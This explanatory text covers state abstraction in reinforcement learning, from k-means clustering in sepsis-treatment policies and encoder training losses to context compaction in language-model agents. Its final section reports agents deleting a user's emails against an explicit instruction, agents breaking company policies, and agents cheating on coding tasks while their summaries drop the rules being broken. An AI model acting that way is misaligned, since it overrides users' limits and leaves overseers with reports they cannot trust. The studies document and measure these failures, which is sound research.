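K-means adds up differences across variables, so leaving some out changes the clusters. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the pipeline with several sets of variables and ran each version 250 times. With all 48 variables, the policy gave neither treatment in 15 per cent of windows. With six variables describing the heart and breathing, this fell to 12 per cent, and the share given the highest vasopressor dose rose from 4 to 6 per cent.

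The six-variable version also had the highest estimated value, with a best lower bound of 96.2 compared with 86.0 for the full set. Drudi and colleagues conclude that these variables carry critical information. This is hard to accept on the scores alone, because the full set also scored lower than six variables picked for being uninformative, including sex, weight and body temperature (87.3), and lower than a policy of never giving either treatment (91.3).

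### Running the clustering again

Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the policy depends on the random start of k-means. They used records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, grouped the current measurements into 100 clusters, and learned a policy on the clusters. They repeated the process four times on the same data, changing only the random start. The four new policies agreed with the first on 26 ± 5 per cent of treatment choices.

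When the experiment was repeated with 200 clusters, agreement between the resulting policies and the original 100-cluster policy fell to 14 ± 2 per cent. The 200-cluster policies were not compared with each other, so this result doesn't establish that finer clusterings are less stable.

If every decision had exactly one best treatment, low agreement would mean frequent mistakes. Two policies that agree on 26 per cent of decisions could both be right on at most those decisions, and at most one could be right on each of the other 74 per cent. On average, the two would therefore choose the best treatment at most $26 + 74/2 = 63$ per cent of the time.

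But many decisions may have several treatments that are almost equally good, and then disagreement between policies matters little. Limited data make it hard to tell which of these treatments is best. With about 13 windows per patient, 100 clusters and 25 actions, each action in each cluster has an average of 100 windows. At a mortality of 21 per cent, and if those windows were independent, an estimated survival rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or about 6 with 200 clusters. The ranking of two doses whose true survival rates differ by one or two points could easily reverse whenever the clusters change.

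The raw percentages are also hard to judge without a baseline. Two policies that picked among 25 actions uniformly at random would agree 4 per cent of the time, but policies that favour the same few actions agree more often by chance. If each policy independently gave no treatment in 40 per cent of cases, they would agree 16 per cent of the time from that action alone.

The experiment therefore doesn't measure value loss, and any one of the five policies might be nearly as good as the others. But a doctor can't treat a dose recommended by one of them as evidence that it is better than the alternatives for that patient, since another random start would usually have produced a different dose. Keeping the clusters fixed and drawing new samples of patients would help show how much of the disagreement comes from limited data alone.

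### How long a time step should be

Komorowski and colleagues concede in their reply that a four-hour window is "quite coarse", and describe it as a compromise between having enough data and capturing sudden changes. Most later work kept the four-hour window. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour windows.

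The length of the window affects the policy as well as the state. A policy with 8-hour windows can't respond to a fall in blood pressure until the next window begins, so lengthening the windows rules out some policies. Shorter windows allow faster responses, but each contains fewer measurements, and a patient's stay becomes a longer chain of decisions.

Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Instead of clusters, they used a trained encoder that summarises the patient's history, and they scaled the fluid levels to the length of the window. They tested every policy on data cut into each of the four window lengths. When the policy's window was longer than the data's, they repeated its action across the shorter windows. When the policy's window was shorter, they could use only its first recommendation in each of the data's windows and assumed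 the recommendation stayed the same.

The table shows the estimated percentage of patients who would survive under the policies learned by the more stable of the two methods. Under the doctors' own treatment, 94.1 per cent survived.

| Policy's window | 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
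| 4 hours | 97.6† | 91.4† | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

† Estimate based on unusually few effective patients.

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies performed best and most consistently overall. But the differences are small, and in 15 of the 16 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval includes the doctors' result. With the other learning method, the 4-hour policy instead scored highest on 8-hour data. The results on 4-hour data are nearly identical partly because the test makes the 1-hour policy repeat its first recommendation for four hours, so it can't use its main advantage.

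The discount factor further complicates the comparison because Sun and Tang trained all the policies with a factor of 0.99 per step, regardless of step length. For a survivor whose record lasts 80 hours, the final reward keeps 90 per cent of its value over ten 8-hour steps but only 45 per cent over eighty 1-hour steps. Training with 1-hour steps therefore favoured reaching the end of the record quickly more strongly than training with 8-hour steps did. A factor of about 0.92 per 8-hour step would have matched the 1-hour discounting.

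The right time step also depends on the treatment decision. *OVISS*, a study of when to start a second vasopressor, used 1-hour steps, according to a summary by The Bottom Line. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 24-hour steps for steroid doses.

### What recent studies use instead of clusters

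*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning from continuous states a year before the AI Clinician appeared, and most recent work does the same. *medR* (2026) normalises 46 variables and learns from them directly, although it keeps the 25 actions. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) uses 44 variables from six consecutive 4-hour windows, which keeps a day of history, and lets the policy choose any dose, which avoids merging different doses into one level.

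Other studies compress the measurements first. As Sun and Tang did, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) trains an encoder, here on 44 variables. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces 41 variables to 11 numbers: a standard score of organ failure and ten principal components, which are the combinations of the other variables that vary most between records. The components have the same weakness as k-means, because a measurement that rarely varies but determines the right treatment may contribute little to them.

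Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, also use discrete groups, but form them by training a decision tree to predict which treatment doctors chose. Each final branch contains patients whom doctors treated in similar ways. Within a branch, severity should have less influence on who received which drug, provided the data include everything that affected both the treatment choice and the outcome. This addresses the problem in the earlier example, where doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases.

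If doctors usually chose the best action, these branches would resemble the best-action-only class, the one class for which planning can fail. Matsson and colleagues avoid that failure because they don't plan over the branches. Their simplest policy gives each patient the most common treatment in that patient's branch. This can make practice more consistent, but it can't show that the usual treatment is wrong.

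### Tests in hospitals

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was not ready for clinical use, but later studies have moved it closer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* examined the effect of its advice using 24 patient scenarios. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two NHS trusts, first without giving the results to the doctors on duty and then showing doctors the recommendations.

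For that second stage, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes bedside computers running the system in real time in four intensive-care units. Syfrah lists the study as observational. Such a study can show whether the system works with live records and whether doctors accept its advice, but without random assignment it is poorly suited to showing whether the policy saves lives. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still calls for prospective evaluation of such systems before hospitals deploy them.

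*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports a randomised trial that assigned patients either to early vasopressors with restricted fluids or to more fluids with later vasopressors. The first strategy resembles the AI Clinician's average recommendation. But the trial applied a fixed protocol to each group, so it can't test whether the 750 clusters identify the patients who need different treatment.

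## Training an encoder

K-means groups patients only by their current measurements, while a trained encoder can take later events into account. The encoder is a neural network $\phi$ that turns an observation $s$ into a short list of numbers, the internal state $z = \phi(s)$. Training adjusts the network to minimize a chosen loss. If two observations can share an internal state without raising the loss, training does not have to separate them. The loss therefore determines which states are merged, without an explicit merging rule.

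### Rebuilding the observation

One common goal is reconstruction. A second network, the decoder $D$, rebuilds the observation from the internal state, and the loss is the squared error over all pixels or measurements:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert s - D(\phi(s)) \rVert^2$$

The encoder keeps everything if the internal state has enough room, and otherwise keeps whatever changes the most pixels by the largest amounts. Suppose a warning lamp is on half the time and covers 4 pixels, which are 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. A passing shadow makes 2,000 other pixels brighter or darker by 0.1. If the encoder has room for only one of these facts, dropping the lamp adds a squared error of $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, since the decoder's best guess for each lamp pixel is 0.5, while dropping the shadow adds $2{,}000 \times 0.01 = 20$. The encoder therefore keeps the shadow, and an agent that should stop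 when the lamp is on can't tell when to stop.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) points out that an encoder trained by reconstruction is reusable across tasks but can store distracting details. Allen and colleagues consider reconstruction misaligned with abstraction, which is meant to discard as much as possible. Predicting the next image pixel by pixel has the same drawback. In Allen and colleagues' small grid world, pixel prediction eventually worked as well as their own method but took about ten times as much training.

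### Predicting what comes next

Contrastive prediction avoids drawing pixels. The network receives the current internal state and several candidates for the next one, of which one is real and the rest come from elsewhere in the data, and it has to pick out the real one. If $f(z,z')$ is the score it gives a candidate, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{f(z_t, z_{t+1})}{\sum_j f(z_t, z_j)}$$

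where the sum covers all the candidates. Making this loss small approximately maximises the mutual information between successive internal states,

$$I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t) = H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information is how much the current internal state reduces uncertainty about the next.

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked whether an encoder that fully maximises a mutual-information objective always supports the optimal policy. They assumed perfect optimisation and data that cover every state. They counted an encoder as sufficient only if all the states it merges have equal optimal Q-values.

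An encoder trained to maximize the mutual information between consecutive states can discard information needed to act optimally. In one counterexample, an agent moves among four states and only $s_2$ gives a reward. From $s_0$ and $s_3$, one action leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$, but the action that leads to $s_2$ from $s_0$ leads to $s_1$ from $s_3$. From $s_1$ and $s_2$, the agent goes to $s_0$ or $s_3$. When actions are random, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the current state leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Merging $s_0$ and $s_3$ lowers these entropies to 1.5 and 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is still 1 bit, but planning on the merged states gives a return of 0.5, compared with an optimum of 1.0.

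Including the action in the prediction prevents this merge. In the example, the resulting quantity, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, is 2 bits with all four states separate and 1 bit after the merge. Rakelly and colleagues call it forward information and prove that maximising it is sufficient for every reward function that depends only on the state. If the internal state and action predict the next state as well as the full observation does, they also predict all later rewards equally well, so merged states must have the same Q-values.

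The proof does not cover rewards that depend on the action. For example, in the continuing task from earlier, action $a$ gives a reward of 10 or 0 depending on a new random draw at each step, and $b$ always gives 4. Each draw is independent of the next, so forward information is zero for every encoder, including one that discards the draw and lowers the agent's average reward per step by 2.

### Predicting the action between two states

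An inverse model receives two successive internal states and predicts the action that came between them:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\log f(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1})$$

This goal is attractive because it lets the encoder ignore anything the agent cannot influence, such as moving clouds. But a driver cannot influence a traffic light either. Rakelly and colleagues observe that a car trained this way may leave the light's colour out of its internal state, and may then drive through a red light.

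The formal counterexample merges two states in which the same action leads to different places. The rewarded move is one action from the first state and the other from the second. Each pair of successive internal states still identifies the action, so the loss is minimal, but planning again achieves half the optimal return. Training the encoder to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help if the merged states have the same reward.

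To see whether these failures occur in practice, the team trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play from a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They then froze each encoder and trained an agent on its output. The encoder trained with the inverse model captured the fruit's position poorly, and its agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action fully determined the gripper's next position, so its current position did not help predict the next one. The encoder trained with contrastive prediction without the action kept almost no information about the gripper, and its agent could do little better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

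Forward information worked in both games. When Rakelly and colleagues added coloured circles to the background, the gap between the training goals widened. Forward information still worked when the circles moved smoothly, but the team warns that it could fail with a more complex moving background, because a small encoder might use its capacity to predict the background.

They also trained networks to match near-optimal Q-values directly. The average error was about the same for good and bad encoders, but the policies based on the bad ones performed worse. They attribute this to small errors in a few states, which can change behaviour considerably. A low average error in Q-values is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has kept the information the policy needs.

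### Making the internal state Markov

Allen and colleagues combine an inverse model with a contrastive goal, and prove that two conditions together make the internal state Markov. Both must hold for every policy that acts on the internal state. First, successive internal states must predict the action exactly as well as the full observations do:

$$P(a \mid z, z') = P(a \mid s, s')$$

The second condition compares how likely a state is after a given internal state with how likely it is overall:

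$$\frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')} = \frac{P(s' \mid z)}{P(s')}$$

Rearranging this shows that the previous internal state gives no extra information about which of the merged ground states the agent is now in. Together with the first condition, this means that the previous action gives none either.

Their four-state example of lost memory shows that the inverse model alone is not enough. The only way into the merged state B is action $a_1$, and the only way out is $a_0$, so an inverse model always identifies the action. But arriving from A reveals which of B's two ground states the agent is in. For that ground state, the ratio on the right is twice the one on the left, and for the other, the ratio on the right is zero.

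The practical loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{inv}} + \beta L_{\text{ratio}} + \eta L_{\text{smooth}}$$

For $L_{\text{ratio}}$, a classifier has to tell real pairs of successive states from shuffled ones. $L_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises successive internal states that are too far apart. An encoder that gives the same output everywhere cannot do well, because its output would not help predict actions or detect shuffled pairs. The method needs no rewards.

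The two conditions do not guarantee that a merge preserves the best policy. Suppose instead that $a_1$ leads from any state to either ground state in B with equal probability. The merge is now Markov, because the past gives no information about the current ground state. But $a_0$ still leads to A from one ground state in B and to the opposite side from the other. If leaving for A earns a reward of 1 and leaving for the other side earns −1, an agent that sees the ground state can wait until $a_0$ would lead to A, while one that sees only B averages 0 each time it leaves. In theory, the training loss avoids this merge because it enforces the ratio for each ground state separately, which is stricter than the theorem requires.

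In a grid world with 36 positions and noisy images, agents trained on the frozen encoder learned as well as agents given their true coordinates. Agents whose encoder was trained with only the inverse loss did equally well, so this test does not show that the second condition is useful. On six simulated robot tasks, adding the combined loss to a strong image-based method sped up learning on four and slowed it on one.

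A state representation can contain the right information and still be hard to learn from. When Allen and colleagues shuffled the labels of the 36 positions, the state remained Markov and contained the same information, but the agent learned much more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that a provably minimal Markov state often failed to improve deep reinforcement learning and sometimes made it worse. They got better results by giving the network several lengths of history, some of it redundant, and letting it select what helps to estimate value.

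### Predicting internal states, rewards and values

Another goal is to predict the next internal state instead of the next observation. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, call this self-prediction:

$$L_{\text{self}} = -\log \hat P(\bar z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The bar means that this term treats the next internal state as a fixed target. The encoder keeps the information needed to predict its own future output, which may be none. If it maps every observation to the internal state 0, the prediction is always correct.

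Even an encoder that avoids this trivial solution can lose information needed to choose the best action. Suppose a game ends when the player presses one of two buttons, and a light shows which button wins. The light has no effect on any later state, so self-prediction can discard it. Adding a loss for predicting the reward, $(\hat R(z_t,a_t) - r_t)^2$, makes the encoder keep the light, because the same button gives different rewards under different lights. DeepMDP trains with both losses. If both predictions match the true rewards and transitions exactly for every action, the encoder is a bisimulation and preserves an optimal policy.

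Ordinary deep reinforcement learning trains the encoder only through the estimate of value:

$$L_Q = \left(Q(z_t,a_t) - \left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z_{t+1},a')\right]\right)^2$$

Some methods add the reward loss but no prediction of later states. If the learned Q-values were equal to the optimal ones, any merge would be safe. During training, though, the encoder can separate states only by using rewards the agent has already found. Suppose a door at the far end of a corridor opens only if a lever at the start is up, and only opening the door gives a reward. Until the agent has opened the door, every reward is 0 and a Q-value of 0 fits everywhere, so the encoder can merge "lever up" with "lever down", even though the agent should pull the lever only if it is down.

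### Imitating a bisimulation metric

Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, trains the distance between internal states to match a bisimulation metric. For two observations with internal states $z_1$ and $z_2$ and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{bis}} = \Big(\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert - |r_1 - r_2| - \gamma\, W\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_1),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid z_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $W$ is a transport cost between the predicted distributions of the next internal state. The encoder should keep differences that affect present or future reward and discard the rest, including a distracting background.

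DBC imitates a metric that compares only average behaviour under the current policy, because the exact metric takes the largest difference over all actions, which is impractical when actions are continuous. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0 in one state, the rewards are reversed in another, and every action ends the episode. An agent that still acts at random gets an average reward of 0.5 in both states, so the distance between them is 0 and the encoder may merge them, although they need opposite actions. Comparing single sampled rewards, as current methods do, doesn't solve this, because the average difference is 0.5 both between the two states and between two visits to the same state.

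Rare rewards cause a more general collapse. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the largest distance between any two states is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{i,j} |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi|$$

where $r_i^\pi$ is the average reward in state $i$ under the current policy. If the agent has not yet found any reward, all distances are 0 and the correct solution is to merge everything. With deterministic transitions, the average distance is the average difference in reward divided by $1-\gamma$. If one step in 1,000 pays 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average distance is about 0.02, while the largest possible is 10. A policy that receives nearly the same input everywhere is also unlikely to find the rewards that would separate the states.

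Errors in the transition model can also make distances grow without end, because nothing in the loss limits the size of the internal state. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong cap that size, give the agent a bonus for reaching states that its model predicts badly, and add an inverse model. They tested these changes on a pole-balancing task that gives a reward only within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method with no bisimulation loss, solved the task. When they added irrelevant noise variables to the state, SAC failed as well, but an agent with the cap and the bonus succeeded.

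*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observed rewards in the metric with random samples from a learned reward predictor. The samples always vary a little, so the distances cannot all shrink to 0, but this noise alone does not show which states differ. If the predictor gives every state the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected absolute difference between samples is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ for every pair, including two visits to the same state. Useful distinctions have to come from the transition model and from the predictor's means, which are trained on rewards summed over several steps.

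### Does bisimulation-style training help?

In the broadest comparison, Luo and colleagues tested five bisimulation methods against SAC and DeepMDP on 34 simulated control tasks, with various kinds of noise added to make 370 combinations of task and setting. One bisimulation method, SimSR, did best on most tasks with numerical sensor readings, and another, RAP, did best on most tasks with images. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were competitive even though neither uses a bisimulation metric.

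Much of SimSR's advantage came from other parts of its design. It also trains on self-prediction and rescales the internal state to a fixed length. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in the internal state to a common mean and spread, to all the methods. The table shows the average reward per episode, out of 1,000, on three of the tasks before and after this change.

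| Method | Walker, running | Quadruped, running | Finger, hard turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 635 → 535 | 234 → 484 | 178 → 496 |
| DeepMDP | 348 → 776 | 381 → 891 | 168 → 926 |
| DBC | 24 → 343 | 220 → 291 | 98 → 96 |
| SimSR | 761 → 762 | 847 → 833 | 885 → 917 |

Adding normalisation to DeepMDP raised its performance to SimSR's level. Removing self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR lowered its performance in noisy tasks.

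Returns alone can't show whether an encoder filters out noise, so the study also measured this directly. Let $d_+$ be the average distance between the internal states of two observations that differ only in noise, and $d_-$ the average distance between those of two randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

$$\frac{d_- - d_+}{d_- + d_+}$$

The measure is 1 for an encoder that ignores all the noise but keeps other differences, and about 0 for one that filters out no noise. To isolate the effect of the metric loss, the team trained a second encoder on that loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. Encoders trained this way filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained on self-prediction. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

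Earlier papers often tested whether an encoder filters out irrelevant detail by placing a greyscale video behind the robot. Luo and colleagues found that this was not much harder for SAC or DeepMDP than a plain background, so success on that test is weak evidence that a bisimulation loss helps with filtering. Independent noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting.

Liang and colleagues got more favourable results. On six robot-arm tasks with images and sparse rewards, their method beat RAP and the other methods they tested, with success rates of up to 87.9 per cent at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4 per cent at pushing one back. Their full method includes a bonus for exploration, but even without it, the metric with predicted rewards beat the one with observed rewards on most of the three tasks they used for this comparison. They used only three random seeds per task.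 Luo and colleagues used at least five, but studied mainly locomotion and only one base algorithm. Together, the studies suggest that self-prediction with normalisation is the better starting point, and that a bisimulation loss may help when rewards are rare, provided it is protected against collapse.

All these experiments used simulators, where a team can run the finished policy and count its rewards. Patient records are harder to learn from. In the AI Clinician's data, only the last of about 14 windows has a reward, so in about 86 per cent of random pairs both windows have a reward of 0, and a bisimulation loss would have to rely mostly on its transition model. The patient's state also includes the fluids and vasopressors already received, so an encoder trained with an inverse model could identify most doses by keeping those totals and discarding everything about the patient's condition.

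### Reusing a frozen encoder

Reusing a frozen encoder for a new task saves compute, but the encoder may have discarded information that the new task needs. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for every parcel it puts on a belt. The parcel's colour affects neither the reward nor what happens next on the belt, so an encoder trained on reward and value, or on a bisimulation metric, can discard it. The company then has the robot sort red parcels to the left and blue ones to the right, with a reward of 1 for each correct placement and −1 for each wrong one. If 70 per cent of the parcels are red, the best policy with the frozen encoder puts them all on the left and earns an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ per parcel, whereas a policy with access to the colour could earn 1.

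While the encoder stays frozen, training the policy for longer cannot produce the best policy for the new reward, because that policy cannot be expressed in terms of the encoder's output. In the earlier example of the two merged docks, the best policy for the new reward was still expressible, and a different learning method could have found it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing details that seem unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations new to the agent.

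Forward information would keep the colour if seeing it now helps to predict the next observation. Its guarantee covers every reward that depends on the state, so the designer does not have to know the later tasks in advance. But the encoder must also keep every other predictable feature, relevant or not. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation could be sufficient for every policy.

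Allen and colleagues also suggest training the encoder without rewards and reusing it for later tasks. Their grid-world experiment offers some support for this, because they chose the goal's position only after training the encoder. In the robot tasks, however, the encoder kept learning with the policy, so those results do not show how well a frozen encoder would transfer.

Vereecken and colleagues choose what the representation keeps by predicting "outcomes", features of the environment that can affect reward but are not specific to one task. They prove that a policy on such a representation can transfer without loss between tasks in which a plan fixed in advance does as well as one that reacts to each state. Transfer is still limited, because the old policy is no use in abstract states that never occurred in the first task.

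## Summarising the history of a language-model agent

Trained encoders turn a history into a list of numbers, while agents built on language models usually turn it into a few paragraphs of text. Such an agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. On each pass, it sends the model its instructions and a record of everything so far, carries out any action the model outputs, such as reading a file or deleting an email, and adds the result to the record.

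The record grows with every call, but a model's context window limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can read at once. When the record nears this limit, often at about 95 per cent of it, most agents ask a model to summarise the work so far and then continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents also carry the shortened record forward. The next summary therefore builds on the previous one, and anything the first omits is lost unless the agent comes across it again.

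An agent could instead store the full record and write a fresh summary for each new request. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, which has a context window of a million tokens, reducing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes per request. Agents therefore write their summaries before they know what they will need them for.

### What a summary has to preserve

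Compaction is a state abstraction in which the ground states are histories. If two histories produce the same summary (and the same recent messages, where the agent keeps those word for word), the model receives the same input and chooses its next action with the same probabilities. The mapping can be random, unlike a fixed clustering, because a model may summarise the same history differently on two occasions. Q-learning fits its values to the merged states, whereas the policy here is usually a fixed, ready-made model that acts on whatever text it receives.

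Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, compare different standards for a summary. Let $p_h$ be the success rate of an agent that reads its full history, and $p_s$ that of the same agent reading only the summary. Let $D$ be the difference between the two agents' action probabilities, added up over the steps of a task. They prove that

$$|p_h - p_s| \le D$$

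A summary that keeps an agent's behaviour nearly the same therefore keeps its success nearly the same, but a summary can also change behaviour without changing success. Chittepu and colleagues required only that success stay nearly the same, because this allows shorter summaries. They searched for small programs that update an agent's notes after each step. These programs cut the model's average input by up to 71 per cent on one set of simulated tasks and 57 per cent on another, with no detectable change in success.

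The looser standard also lets a summary drop things the user cares about. Suppose an agent has to clear out an inbox, and its score depends only on whether the unwanted emails are gone. Two histories differ in whether the user has said to delete nothing without approval. Under this score, they have the same rewards and the same future, so merging them can satisfy even bisimulation, although the user wants different actions in each. The guarantee covers only the reward it was proved for, as with the delivery robot's docks.

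Suppose a fifth of users give such an instruction. Deleting at once is worth 1 to the other users and −9 to these, while asking first is worth 0.9 to everyone. With the full history, the best policy is to ask only the users who gave the instruction, which averages 0.98. If the summary omits the instruction, the best policy the agent can follow is to ask everyone, which averages 0.9, whereas deleting at once averages −1. Omitting the instruction would do little harm if it made the agent more cautious, but compaction doesn't do that, and a summary that lists "delete the promotional emails" as the next step makes deleting at once more likely.

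Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train an agent to preserve behaviour as well as to succeed. After each compaction, they compare the probabilities of the agent's actions given the summary with their probabilities given the original history. If the agent would delete an email with probability 0.3 after reading the summary but 0.001 after reading the history, their measure of divergence is

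$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.001} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.999} \approx 1.46$$

even if the task score is identical. With a small model, this training solved 4.6 percentage points more research questions and 4.3 points more software tasks than training on success alone. But the comparison stops at the next compaction, so a rule that does not come into play before then has no effect on it.

### The inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant connected to Yue's email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until told to. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent then lost the instruction.

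The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Accounts of the damage differ, and Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Yue offered the explanation but was not certain of it, because Yue had tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files and may have missed one.

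Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the episode into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and could list, read and delete emails. The researchers asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, the agent compacted it, and a scripted message then asked it to carry on without authorising any deletion. Across 100 sessions (20 random seeds for each of five versions of that message), the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions.

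The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). Sessions with the same seed are probably not independent, so these percentages are rough.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. A session that Wang and colleagues reproduce suggests why some deletions continued. Its summary had also changed the task description to deleting promotional and spam emails, so a user who repeated the rule would have contradicted the agent's own notes.

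The team then inserted 15 different rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and checked whether each summary still contained the rule. On average, 17 per cent of the rules survived. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none, as expected for rules placed at the start. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting. In tool-using sessions of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 per cent. Labelling a rule as important helped, in one case raising retention from 9 to 22 per cent.

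An inserted rule is largely unrelated to the conversation around it, which may make it easier to drop. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software issues. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

### Steady scores and missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on longer tasks. Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch, or trained small language models. The team varied when the agents compacted their context, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average.

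Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000. The experiment used only a few tasks and two runs of each, so it could have missed small effects.

The program-building prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. In this set-up the summary also replaces the prompt, so a rule lasts only as long as each summary repeats it. Although the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude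 Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

These losses do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even cause the losses, since an agent that is breaking a rule has little incentive to write that rule down.

They attribute the steady scores to the files on disk. After compaction, an agent can reread its code and work out what remains to be done, but the code does not contain rules about how to do the work. To test this on real users, they took 44 coding sessions from a public collection and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

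Overall, these summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions, compared with 17 per cent in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a general rate for compaction. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions described features to build, and a different agent running other models wrote the summaries.

### Does the rule survive?

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether losing a rule leads an agent to break it. Each session opens with a company policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continues with routine work, and ends with a request that the policy forbids. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. With the full history, no model broke the policy. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of sessions. The rate ranged from 0 for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent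 for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When the models were never given the policy, they did what it would have forbidden in 47 per cent of sessions.

Chen also sorted 405 compacted sessions, from several test conditions, by whether the summary still contained the policy. The agents broke the policy in none of the 90 sessions where it did and in 38 per cent of the other 315. Sessions that produce poor summaries might be harder in other ways, which could also explain the difference. Chen therefore gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the policy, and it broke the policy 60 per cent of the time. Adding the policy back to the same summary reduced this to 0.

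In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the acting model broke the policy, with 15 sessions for each pair.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The summariser mattered more than the agent. GLM's good record came from its own summaries, and with DeepSeek's summaries it broke the policy in about half the sessions. A team that tests a model with one summariser and deploys it with another has therefore not tested the system it deploys.

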